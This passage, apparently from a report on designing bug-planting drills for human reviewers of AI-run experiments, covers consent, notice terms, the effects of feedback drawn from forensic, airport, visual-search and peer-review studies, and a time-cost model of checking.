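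Much of the harm came from a lack of records. No maintainer had a list of the planted patches, so when trust broke down, maintainers came to suspect hundreds of honest ones. Cook (2021), who posted the board's report, later agreed in an email that the maintainers' public messages should have separated the deliberate flaws from the accidental ones more clearly. A laboratory could similarly come to suspect a colleague whose agent makes an honest mistake during a secret drill. A registry that somebody other than the planter can consult would show within minutes whether the mistake was planted.

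IEEE S&P suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated software project, which would have been at least as informative and much less risky. Such an experiment would solve the containment problem, and volunteers could consent to it. But they would know they were in a study, so, like an announced session, it would probably measure what reviewers can do when they try. To measure ordinary reviewing, the researchers could have asked the project's leaders to announce that some patches over the coming year would be tests, and to let one trusted maintainer keep the list of test patches and block them from being merged.

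The case also shows that consent from reviewers may not be enough. IEEE S&P was divided on whether the maintainers were research subjects, but had no doubt that the study violated the autonomy of people affected indirectly. In an AI laboratory, people affected indirectly include the owner of the experiment the builder alters and any colleague waiting for its result. The drill's organiser should also get the owner's agreement, at least in general terms.

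### Mock cases in forensic laboratories

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, tests its analysts by mixing mock cases into their ordinary casework. The analysts know about the practice but not which cases are mock. The programme began in September 2015 with mock blood samples and was later extended to six forensic disciplines.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, explains how the programme works. The quality division, which is separate from the sections that do the testing, buys blood with a known alcohol content and puts it in the kit that police officers use. It invents a suspect, fills in the forms, and reserves a real police case number. An officer who has agreed to help is named on the request. The kit then goes to the police property room, where case managers collect it with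 the real evidence. The managers also handle most contact with the police, so analysts have little chance to discover that a case is fictitious.

The centre aimed for mock cases to make up 5% of each discipline's caseload, which in firearms meant about one a month. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers show a goal of 28 blind tests a month across all disciplines, with 29 submitted in March and 28 in April. That is only about 1% of the more than 30,000 requests the centre handles each year, although that total probably includes work outside the programme.

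Analysts rarely spotted the tests, identifying fewer than 5% of 317 mock toxicology cases and 4 of 141 mock fingerprint cases (2.8%, 95% interval about 1% to 7%). They recognised some because the handwriting was neater than a police officer's, or because cases in the same rack had nearly consecutive numbers. A fingerprint specialist recognised one item because "no one holds a crowbar like this".

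These figures include only the tests that analysts reported. To encourage reporting, the director offered a bet. An analyst who correctly identified a test won a $10 coffee-shop gift card, and one who guessed wrong paid a dollar. The director gave out about a dozen cards in four years. The bet gave the quality division a list of clues to remove, and staff apparently enjoyed it. In a bug-planting drill, though, it might encourage reviewers to look for signs of planting instead of errors.

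A reviewer who recognises a drill package also learns more than a Houston analyst who spots a mock blood sample. The reviewer then knows that the package has a flaw, while the analyst still doesn't know how much alcohol the sample contains. If reviewers recognised 5% of planted bugs this way and found 70% of the rest, the measured detection rate would be 71.5% instead of 70%, a small error. But an experiment contains many more possible clues than a tube of blood, so reviewers could recognise more of the bugs. That is another reason to leave the same traces in some sound packages, and to say so in the notice.

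*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases in which examiners never wrongly matched a bullet or cartridge case to another, and never wrongly ruled out a match. But they called 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer inconclusive. The centre accepts this answer when the evidence is poor, and it had deliberately made many of the cases hard. A reviewer who worries about a drill could likewise send back every difficult package with "I can't be sure". The scoring rule should specify whether that response counts as finding the bug. Normally it shouldn't count unless the reviewer identifies the flaw.

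Few forensic laboratories have followed Houston's example. A 2014 survey cited by CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, found that 98% of laboratories ran proficiency tests but only 10% ran blind ones.

### Does notice alone keep reviewers alert?

If telling reviewers that bugs might be planted were enough to make them careful, a laboratory could skip building the bugs. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* argues that analysts work better when any case might be a test. This is plausible, because people often behave differently when they think someone is watching. An ideal reviewer would also start flagging bugs on weaker evidence as soon as they heard the injection rate.

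The evidence is weaker than the argument. Houston announced its programme and started the mock cases at about the same time, so the effect of the announcement can't be separated from the effect of the cases. Its analysts also got all the toxicology, fingerprint and firearms tests up to the end of 2018 right, which leaves no room to show an improvement. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew that planted images were used to monitor their performance, and they got immediate feedback on each one. They still missed about a fifth of the real prohibited items in covert tests, though they might have missed more without the programme.

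The effect of a notice is also likely to fade. If people judge how common flaws are partly by how often they report one, a reviewer who hears about a drill in January and has found nothing by June has good reason to doubt the notice. A laboratory that announces a drill but plants nothing is also deceiving its staff, who may ignore its next notice. A notice may make reviewers more careful for a few weeks, but a laboratory should not rely on it for longer unless it plants some bugs.

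### Can an employee freely agree?

Some employees are happy to take part. The Houston centre explained the programme before it began and promised to treat any errors it exposed like any other quality problem. It also ran a blind tasting of chocolate chip cookies to make the idea less threatening. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* reports almost no resistance, but its account of the programme relies mainly on interviews with the centre's managers, and staff who disliked the tests may not have told them.

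The programme also benefits Houston's analysts, who testify in court. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, Moral, Hundl and colleagues list added confidence in that testimony among the benefits. Reviewers in an AI laboratory don't testify, so a good score may bring them little, while a bad one could be embarrassing or worse.

This arguably isn't consent, because an employee who refuses may be penalised later, even if nobody threatens them. A new reviewer on a temporary visa is in a much weaker position than a senior researcher. One commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) compared the Linux study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to staff. Another replied that a senior person approves such exercises and that the terms of employment cover them. That makes an exercise authorised, but it doesn't mean that each employee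 has freely agreed to it.

A laboratory should treat notice and consent separately. Employers may check the quality of work, so a laboratory can make a drill part of the job if it gives reviewers clear notice and limits what it does with their scores. It should ask for consent only where reviewers can refuse without consequences, for example to extra practice sessions or to the use of their results in a publication. Someone other than their manager should collect their answers to these requests and keep them private.

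### The terms of the notice

The table suggests wording for a notice that reviewers receive before the first bug goes out.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The drill measures how often our review process misses errors. |
| Method | About 5% of packages carry a planted bug. We will tell you afterwards which ones did. |
| Who sees scores | You and the drill's organiser see yours. Managers see team totals. |
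| Appraisal and dismissal | We will not use drill scores in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. |
| Opting out | You may ask us not to keep an individual score, without giving a reason. |
| Debriefing | We will explain each planted bug to you and discuss the team's results twice a year. |
| Retention | We will delete the link between your name and your results after 12 months. |
| Publication | We will not publish your results without ethics review and your permission. |

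The notice should state a purpose narrow enough to rule out some uses of the scores. A purpose such as "to support excellence in review" would permit almost any use. If the laboratory later wants to use the scores for something else, such as choosing who reviews the most expensive experiments, it should issue a new notice and apply it only to results collected from then on.

Team totals can reveal individual scores. In a group of two, each reviewer can work out the other's score by subtracting their own. Even in a group of six, a manager may guess whose results lowered the total if only one person reviewed a certain kind of experiment. The organiser should therefore avoid breaking down the results by project or by week.

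Letting people leave the drill entirely could distort the measurement. Suppose two of the six reviewers opt out, and they would have found 50% of planted bugs while the other four find 70%. The measured rate would be 70%, although the whole team's rate is about 63%. The loss of precision matters less, because having 100 planted bugs instead of 150 widens the 95% interval only from 62–77% to 60–78%. Letting reviewers opt out of individual scores, as in the table, avoids the distortion because their results still count towards the team's total.

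Debriefing was one of the things missing from the Linux study. It should include people who were never shown a planted bug, since they may have spent months wondering whether they had missed one. Debriefing also gives reviewers a chance to complain, for example that a planted bug wasn't a flaw or that the drill has made them suspicious of a colleague's work.

The organiser must keep the registry for as long as any copy of an altered file exists, which could be many years. The reviewers' names don't have to be kept that long, so the organiser can store them in a separate file linked by a code and delete that file on schedule. Comparisons between years need only the team's totals and the descriptions of the bugs.

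### When scores affect someone's job

Scores have much stronger consequences for airport screeners. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports, on the basis of EU regulation, require remedial training for screeners whose hit rate on planted images falls below a minimum. These screeners may return to work only after passing a test of how well they interpret X-ray images. Buser and colleagues add that some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

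The rule sensibly uses the planted images only to trigger the training, and uses a separate test to decide whether the screener can go back to work. But Buser and colleagues say that scores should be highly reliable even when they are used to assign remedial training, and a reviewer's yearly score is far less reliable than they recommend.

Suppose the laboratory in the running example sent any reviewer who found fewer than 15 (60%) of their 25 planted bugs to remedial training. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 70% would fall below that line by chance in about one year out of ten. If all six reviewers had a true rate of 70%, the chance that at least one of them was sent to training in a given year would be 46%. A reviewer with a true rate of only 50% would avoid training about one year in five.

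Attaching consequences to the scores would also change what they measure. Reviewers whose pay depended on their scores would have good reason to object to sound experiments more often, warn each other about recent bugs, and study the builder's habits.

A laboratory that has to decide whether someone is fit to review should therefore use an announced test with a pass mark set in advance. Under the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Quality Manual* (2026), blind tests similarly don't replace the formal performance checks that accreditation requires. A section of the center may use a blind test as an internal proficiency test only if it documents the test as one and sets the criteria for an acceptable result beforehand.

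The promise not to use scores for dismissal shouldn't protect misconduct. If the access log shows that a reviewer approved 40 packages without opening them, the laboratory can act on the log, whether or not any of them contained a planted bug. The notice should mention this so that reviewers don't mistake the promise for immunity.

### When a drill becomes research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A drill that a laboratory runs only to manage its own reviews is normally quality control. If the laboratory plans from the start to publish what it learns about human reviewers, or randomly assigns them to different kinds of feedback to find out what works in general, it is probably doing human-subjects research. An intention to publish is a strong sign that the drill has a research purpose, though publishing isn't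 the legal test.

These rules mainly bind federally funded work, so a private company may have no legal duty to follow them. An independent ethics review before planting the first bug would still be wise. IEEE S&P called it a mistake to let the Linux researchers seek a decision afterwards. It also announced a standing ethics committee that can reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a review board had approved the study.

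Ethics review doesn't require the laboratory to reveal which packages are altered. Reviewers can consent to a study knowing that some packages contain planted bugs, and learn the details later. One of the researchers who first complained about the Linux study said in the LWN discussion that studies may go ahead without informed consent only in very limited cases and under close independent oversight. A drill seldom needs that exception, since Houston's experience suggests that people who know about blind tests still rarely recognise them.

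Sometimes a team decides to publish after an ordinary drill has produced an interesting result. The data that Buser and colleagues analysed came from an airport's routine monitoring of 728 screeners, and a university ethics board approved their study. A laboratory could do the same, but six reviewers would be much easier to identify. Colleagues would recognise the person behind "one reviewer found 8 of 25". The team should publish only combined results, and ask each reviewer again before including theirs, because agreeing to quality control two years earlier did not mean agreeing to appear in a paper.

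## Feedback after a caught or missed bug

Under the notice in the previous section, reviewers receive an explanation of each planted bug and discuss the team's results twice a year. Both kinds of feedback can change how someone reviews. A reviewer who learns that they missed a bug may object more readily, which is a change of criterion. They may also get better at recognising that kind of flaw, which is a gain in sensitivity. Experiments on feedback have mostly found changes of criterion, and a laboratory whose detection rate rises after reviewers learn about a few planted bugs could easily mistake a change of criterion for a gain in skill.

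### Timing, unit and content

Feedback can come as soon as the reviewer decides, at the end of a session, or once a month. It can cover a single bug, the reviewer's own detection rate, or the team's rate. It can give only the result, or also explain the flaw and where the evidence for it was. The examples in the table use the leak described earlier, in which the script removed test questions from only one model's training data.

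| Feedback | Example | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Single bug, result only | "The package you approved on Tuesday had a planted bug." | That they can miss a flaw |
| Single bug, explained | "The script calls the filter in only one branch, and the log lists removed questions for only one model." | What to check in the next script |
| Personal rate | "You found 18 of your 25 planted bugs this year." | Whether they miss many flaws, but not which kinds |
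| Team rate | "Together we found 105 of 150." | How far anyone should trust an approval |

Monthly detection rates are mostly noise in a drill of this size. In the running example, each reviewer gets about two planted bugs a month, so someone whose true detection rate is 70% will score 100% in about half of all months and 0% in one month out of eleven. The team's monthly rate isn't much more precise, since finding 9 of 12 bugs gives a 95% interval from 47% to 91%. Rates make more sense in the half-yearly discussion, and feedback between those discussions should be about single bugs.

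### Why accurate feedback can lead to more misses

Telling people after every decision whether they were right may make them miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. In each, the target was rare in one condition (present in 1% to 30% of displays) and common in the other (40% to 60%). Rarity shifted people's criterion towards answering "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The shift was larger by 0.97 (0.08 to 1.86) in studies that gave feedback after every display than in studies that gave none.

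Feedback at the end of a block of displays had no reliable effect on the criterion shift. The estimate was 0.14, with an interval from -0.27 to 0.55, where positive values mean a smaller shift. This estimate is based on six comparisons from a single publication, which is too little evidence to conclude that end-of-session feedback has no effect on the criterion.

The result for immediate feedback is uncertain too. Its interval almost reaches zero, and the studies with feedback may differ from the others in other ways. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. However, direct experiments are consistent with the result. In one cited by Caruso and colleagues, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, and rarity made both groups stricter only when they received feedback.

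The likely reason is the mix of mistakes that people hear about. When flaws are rare, people have few to miss, so nearly all the corrections they get are for objecting to sound work. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suggest that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. The table applies this idea to the reviewer from the first section, who finds 70% of flaws and objects to 10% of sound experiments. The last column gives the reviewer's detection rate if they shift their criterion until misses and false alarms are equally common, with sensitivity (d′) fixed at 1.8.

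| Prevalence | Misses per 100 experiments | False alarms per 100 experiments | Detection rate after balancing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 9.9 | 26% |
| 6% | 1.8 | 9.4 | 48% |
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 66% |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 82% |

At a prevalence of 1%, this reviewer would learn of roughly 33 false alarms for every miss. At 50%, they would learn of roughly three misses for every false alarm, so the same habit would make them object more often. Real people probably don't balance their mistakes this exactly, but the table shows why accurate feedback can shift the criterion in either direction.

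Reviewers of AI-run experiments get even more one-sided feedback. If they object to sound work, the agent or a colleague often shows them they were wrong, but they seldom hear about a flaw they missed. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes a similar imbalance at airports, where screeners may learn what was in a bag they stopped but probably not what was in one they let through.

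In the running example with AI checkers, a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 10% could hear about nearly 50 mistaken objections a year, but would probably hear nothing about the one or two real errors they missed. The drill adds seven or eight misses that they hear about, which gives them a more balanced view of their own mistakes.

People who get no feedback can drift in the other direction. Wolfe describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. A reviewer who seldom meets a serious flaw might start objecting to trivial ones. This effect is less reliable than the shift to a stricter criterion that feedback produces, and in search tasks it is often too small to detect.

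### Feedback on planted bugs alone

A drill's organiser can give accurate feedback only where they know the answer, which is mostly in the altered packages. The reveals therefore all concern flaws and never confirm that a reviewer was right to approve something.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a close laboratory equivalent of bug-planting drills. Participants looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary displays, and got no feedback on those displays. For some participants, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a T, and the researchers circled it in red after the participant responded. These participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare. Scattering the extra displays worked about as well as showing them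 in a concentrated burst.

The circles themselves may have contributed little. In a later experiment with two target letters, 38 of the 81 people got no feedback on the extra displays. Across both groups, people found 69% of ordinary targets in the session without extra displays and 74% in the session with them. The group with feedback found more targets overall, but its gain from the extra displays was not significantly larger than the other group's, so some of its lead may be a chance difference between the groups.

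Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra displays help mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people missed about 30% of the extra targets, and an unnoticed target can't change expectations. Likewise, a missed bug can't change a reviewer's expectations if the organiser never reveals it.

False alarms stayed rare partly because a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks straight at it. The same kind of feedback led to more false alarms when targets were harder to identify. In the second experiment of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people looked for blurred discs that imitated tumours. The researchers added known targets, with feedback, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people read each image, this raised the share of targets found but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%, so people became no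 better at telling targets from non-targets. Judging an experiment is more like judging a blurred disc than finding a T, so giving reviewers feedback only on planted bugs will probably increase false alarms.

A laboratory can offset this by also giving feedback on clean controls. With 60 planted bugs and 80 clean controls a year, 43% of the experiments with known answers would be flawed, and reviewers would learn when they had objected to something two experts found sound. This feedback is most useful where objections tend to go unresolved, for instance because the agent rewrites whatever a reviewer objects to and nobody checks whether the reviewer was right. It adds less where colleagues already settle every objection, because reviewers there already hear about plenty of false alarms.

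### How one session affects the next

Wolfe's study shows how long such changes can last. On DiagnosUs, the labelling platform that Epping and colleagues also used, 803 people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each session had 80 photographs, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and participants got either accurate feedback after every answer or no feedback at all. They could do up to four sessions a day for six days. Wolfe compared 2,080 pairs of consecutive sessions to see how the conditions in one affected answers in the next.

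After a session with 20% melanomas and feedback, people called fewer photographs melanomas in the next session, whatever its conditions. After a session with 50% melanomas and feedback, they called more. Sessions without feedback had no clear effect on the ones that followed. The shifts were small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, and people's ability to tell melanomas from the other photographs hardly changed.

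Wolfe found that feedback affected people's criterion just as strongly in the second half of the following session as in the first half, although earlier work had suggested that people base their criterion on the last few dozen images. The effect also held when the sessions were more than two hours apart, and in some cases days apart. Wolfe compares the effect to education because people appeared to have learned how to respond. Medical students were the most accurate group, but feedback shifted their criterion in the same way.

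The condition that made people stricter about reporting a target had a prevalence of 20%, the same as the share of real errors in the running example without AI checkers. Giving reviewers the complete results of an expert audit, with every right and wrong decision marked, might therefore make them more willing to approve experiments. Feedback on a burst in which half of the experiments are flawed should have the opposite effect. At some prevalence between 20% and 50%, feedback must leave the criterion unchanged, but nobody knows what that prevalence is for experiment review.

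The study gives some support to the quarterly bursts suggested earlier, but those would be much smaller and further apart. Wolfe's participants judged 80 images in a session and returned to the task within days, while a reviewer would judge ten experiments and then work for three months before the next burst. The participants were also volunteers competing for prizes, and only one described themselves as a dermatologist.

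### False feedback

If hearing about misses makes people look harder, an organiser could also tell reviewers about misses that never happened. Schwark and colleagues tested this kind of false feedback on people searching for letters. In 20% of the displays without a target, participants were told that they had missed one. They then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Participants also earned points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones, so it is hard to tell what the false feedback did by itself.

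In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing around 40%. Another group read that they were missing about 16%, and a third got no feedback. Everyone in a group read the same numbers, however well they were doing.

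The people given bad news missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from clear images did not change significantly. They also took longer to decide that an image was clear. Good news had no measurable effect on detection. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues falsely told people that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average, hoping to reduce both. False alarms rose, and misses did not fall significantly.

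Each participant saw only four of these messages, so a summary at the end of a session can change people's criterion if it is alarming enough. This is a reason not to read too much into the lack of an effect for block-level feedback in the meta-analysis. An accurate but unlucky score could also shift the criterion, as the false scores did. A reviewer told that they missed both of last month's planted bugs may spend the next few weeks objecting to sound work.

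False feedback would work badly in an AI laboratory even if everyone thought it acceptable. A reviewer will ask which line of code was wrong, whereas a person looking at mammograms can't ask to see the cancer they supposedly missed. To answer the reviewer, the organiser would have to invent a flaw in a sound experiment, and the reviewer might then reject other experiments for the same imaginary reason. Invented scores are harder to check, but they would distort the figures the team uses to decide how much to trust its reviews.

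A false reveal would also break the notice's promise of an honest debriefing, and reviewers who discovered it would have reason to doubt all the true ones. In Kunar and colleagues' first experiment, the group given bad news also rated their own effort and motivation lowest, so the lie may do harm even while people believe it.

An honest message may work as well. In another experiment, Kunar and colleagues had 20 people read about the harm done by wrong diagnoses and the importance of careful searching, while 20 others read neutral facts about screening. The first group missed fewer cancers, with no measurable rise in false alarms. This was still mainly a change of criterion, and the groups were small. A laboratory could similarly tell reviewers what happened the last time a flawed result got through.

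### Does feedback teach anything lasting?

A reviewer who becomes more skilled should find more flaws without objecting to more sound work, and still do so months later. In the most relevant long-term test, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted errors in papers and trained the people who reviewed them for the medical journal BMJ.

About 600 BMJ reviewers took part. The researchers took three published reports of clinical trials, disguised their origin, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. After reviewing the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a trial. Everyone received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about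 six months after that.

| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found nearly one more error than the control group. On the third, the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the first paper and for multiple comparisons. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors on the third paper than on the second, but the control group improved by more, so the narrower gap does not show that the trained reviewers forgot their training. The control group may have learned from taking part, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to spot.

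Even the trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often, and warned editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Fewer than 40% of reviewers who did not recommend rejecting a paper had spotted the biased randomisation.

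Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. On the third, it was 91% compared with 74%. The difference in rejection rates therefore persisted more than the advantage in finding errors. Every paper was badly flawed, so rejection was always the right answer, and the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more of the papers that were sound. Naming a specific error is better evidence of skill than recommending rejection, but reviewers will also name more of the planted errors simply by listing more complaints.

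The BMJ training was general instruction, whereas a drill can show each reviewer what they personally missed, but there is little evidence that individual feedback works better. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which written feedback from editors did not improve reviews. Such studies can be small, though. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomised trials, includes one on editors' feedback in which only 35 of the initial 51 reviewers could be analysed. A trial that small could easily fail to detect a useful improvement.

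Many companies already run similar drills on their staff by sending simulated phishing emails, which try to get people to click a link or enter a password. An employee who falls for one usually lands on a training page that gives immediate feedback and an explanation. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The training page did not make employees more resistant, and those who received it became, if anything, more likely to fall for later emails. The researchers suspect that it gave people a false sense of security.

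*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who got training after a mistake had a lower failure rate than those who got none, but by less than two percentage points. Most people spent very little time on the training page.

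Feedback should work better on reviewers than on these employees, because finding flaws is a reviewer's job, while an employee who clicks a bad link was trying to do something else and wants to get back to it. The phishing results are still a reason not to treat an automatic message as teaching. An organiser who emails a paragraph about the filter doesn't know whether the reviewer read it, and a reviewer who concludes that the drill will catch whatever they miss may become less careful.

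### Turning a miss into practice

Before explaining a missed bug, the organiser should find out why the reviewer missed it. Becker and colleagues did this for visual search by tracking the eyes of 32 people, which let them separate targets people never looked at from targets people looked at but failed to recognise. The extra displays reduced the share of targets people never looked at from 18% to 12.5%, but made no significant difference to how often people failed to recognise a target they had looked at.

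A laboratory could use its access logs to make the same distinction. A reviewer who never opened the data preparation script needs to know that the evidence was there, while one who read it and saw nothing wrong needs an explanation of why filtering only one model's data makes the comparison unfair. If drills work on reviewers as they did on Becker and colleagues' participants, they will mainly get reviewers to open the right files, and reviewers will need the explanation to understand the bugs.

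The organiser can also delay the explanation for a few minutes, telling the reviewer only that the package contains a planted bug and letting them look again. If the reviewer now finds it quickly, they had the knowledge and probably lacked time or suspicion. If they still can't find it, they have something to learn. Either way, the reviewer has done some searching, unlike the employees who closed the training page.

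Feedback should come within a day or two, while the reviewer remembers which files they opened and what they made of them, but it need not come within seconds. Caruso and colleagues mention research in which delayed feedback disrupted the learning people do without noticing but left deliberate learning intact. A short delay might therefore preserve most of the value of an explanation while shifting the reviewer's criterion for flagging a bug less than immediate feedback would, although no one has tested this with reviewers.

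The organiser can treat real errors that reviewers missed but the expert audit found in the same way. They are the laboratory's best teaching material because they show no signs of having been planted. The organiser can go through them with the whole team so that people learn about omitted controls without making the mistake themselves.

To test whether explanations improve reviewers' skill, the team could choose two kinds of bug that are about equally hard to find and plant them equally often. The organiser would explain every bug of one kind after the decision, but for the other kind would tell reviewers only whether they had caught it. If reviewers merely become more suspicious, they should find more of both kinds and object to more of the clean controls. If they learn from the explanations, detection should rise mainly for the explained kind, with few extra false alarms. However, with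 75 bugs of each kind in a year, the team would have a good chance of noticing an improvement only if explanations raised detection from 70% to nearly 90%.

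## What drills cost in reviewer time

Several people spend time building each planted bug, checking it, reviewing the package that contains it and explaining it afterwards. A drill can also slow down the review of experiments with no planted bug, because reviewers who expect one may check everything for longer. This extra checking is harder to notice than the work on the bugs and can take more time.

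### A time budget

Suppose an ordinary review takes an hour, so the six reviewers in the running example spend 3,000 hours a year on their 3,000 reviews. An hour may be too low, since *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites a figure of 109 minutes for experts reviewing AI output on professional tasks that take 404 minutes by hand. The other times in the table are guesses that a laboratory should replace with its own figures.

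| Task | Time per bug | 60 bugs | 150 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the bug, rerunning and filling in the registry | 3 hours | 180 hours | 450 hours |
| Validation by two experts | 1 hour | 60 hours | 150 hours |
| Writing up the find (30 minutes, for 70% of bugs) | 21 minutes | 21 hours | 53 hours |
| Reveal and explanation, for reviewer and organiser | 30 minutes | 30 hours | 75 hours |
| One extra review | 1 hour | 60 hours | 150 hours |
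| Total | 5 hours 51 minutes | 351 hours | 878 hours |

After the planted bug is revealed, the clean version needs an extra review. The same reviewer might do it in half an hour but may look only at the part that changed. A new reviewer needs the full hour and is more likely to notice a real error elsewhere.

On these figures, planting 60 bugs adds about 12% to the laboratory's review time, and planting 150 adds 29%. More than half of the added time goes to building bugs, including some that are never used. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak had to replace his first batch of planted errors because AI models found them too easily, and he needed several rounds to get the difficulty right.

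AI can reduce the work of building bugs. Zubeldia and colleagues paid $0.87 in model fees to plant 177 errors in astrophysics papers, and $167 to have other models judge which errors the AI reviewers had found and which of the reviewers' complaints were false. For the machine learning papers, planting cost $40 and judging cost $97. These errors were edits to a paper's text, so no code had to be rerun. If AI cut the building time in a drill from three hours per bug to one, 60 bugs would take 231 hours instead of 351, but the experts, the reviewer and the organiser would still have as much work to do.

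The table leaves out any extra time that reviewers spend on the other experiments. Five more minutes on each would add about 240 hours a year, more than it takes to build 60 bugs. Whether that time is wasted depends on how long reviewers should spend checking each experiment.

### How long checking is worth it

Lijo's model of checking puts a price on those minutes. Suppose a share q of experiments contain one flaw that matters, and the reviewer searches each experiment for V minutes. If a flaw is present and the reviewer hasn't found it yet, they are as likely to find it in the next minute as in any other. This assumption, which comes from the naval search theory of the 1940s, gives:

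chance of finding the flaw = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the mean time a reviewer takes to find a flaw. If κ is 20 minutes, the reviewer has a 39% chance of finding the flaw within 10 minutes, 63% within 20 and 95% within an hour.

A flaw that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. A missed flaw costs c minutes to deal with later, and c is larger than R. The expected cost of an experiment, in minutes, is therefore:

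V + q × R × (1 − exp(−V/κ)) + q × c × exp(−V/κ)

Another minute of checking costs a minute. It also makes a miss less likely, which saves (q × (c − R) ÷ κ) × exp(−V/κ) minutes on average. The saving shrinks as the search goes on, because the longer a reviewer has searched without success, the less likely it is that there is anything to find. The reviewer should stop when another minute would save only a minute. Setting the saving equal to 1 and solving for V gives:

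best V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

When the error rate q is below q†, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so checking doesn't pay.

If κ = 20, R = 60 and c = 3,000, so that a missed flaw wastes 50 hours of work, then q† is 20 ÷ 2,940, or 0.68%.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of flaws found | Flaws missed per 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 minutes | 32% | 6.8 |
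| 6% | 43 minutes | 89% | 6.8 |
| 20% | 68 minutes | 97% | 6.8 |

The last column is the same in every row. If an AI agent makes fewer errors, a reviewer who follows the formula spends less time checking and misses as many flaws as before. Approved work becomes more reliable only when the error rate falls below q†, where the reviewer stops checking.

### What planting adds to every review

In the running example with AI checkers, planting bugs raises the share of experiments with a flaw from 1% to about 6%. A reviewer who sets their checking time as if every flaw were real will spend 43 minutes on each experiment instead of 8. Over 3,000 experiments a year, that adds about 1,780 hours, twice the time it takes to build and run the 150 planted bugs.

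The longer checks do find real errors. The reviewers now catch about 27 of the 30 instead of 10, which saves roughly 830 hours of later work. The laboratory still loses about 950 hours a year, or 19 minutes per experiment. Lijo derives a formula for this loss:

loss per experiment = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

where m is the true error rate divided by the rate the reviewer acts on. Here m is about one-sixth. When 20% of experiments contain real errors, planting only raises the prevalence to 24%, and the loss is about 20 seconds per experiment.

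Planting bugs can therefore be worthwhile in this model only if reviewers would otherwise check too little, perhaps because they underestimate how common errors are. If 20% of experiments are flawed but a reviewer believes only 2% are, they check for 22 minutes instead of 68, and the laboratory loses 134 minutes per experiment. By contrast, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are wastes only 28 minutes. Revealing a few missed bugs might correct an underestimate, but so might showing the reviewer the results of an expert audit.

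Reviewers might also underestimate how much time a missed flaw loses the laboratory. Suppose the true loss is 30,000 minutes because the results decide how the laboratory trains an expensive model. If 1% of experiments are flawed, the best checking time is 54 minutes per experiment. Reviewers who think the loss is 3,000 minutes check for only 8 minutes. A drill that pushes them to 43 minutes saves the laboratory more than two hours per experiment, but telling them the true loss would be simpler.

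If each missed flaw loses the laboratory 3,000 minutes and only 1% of experiments are flawed, a drill can save almost no time by making reviewers more careful. Approving everything unread would lose only 1.7 minutes more per experiment than the best possible checking, or about 85 hours a year. Planting even 60 bugs takes four times as long.

### Where the model is weak

The results depend heavily on κ, which nobody has measured for AI-run experiments. If an hour of searching finds 70% of flaws, κ is about 50 minutes and q† rises to 1.7%. At that threshold, a reviewer who knew that 1% of experiments were flawed would not check at all, while one responding to a prevalence of 6% would check for about an hour.

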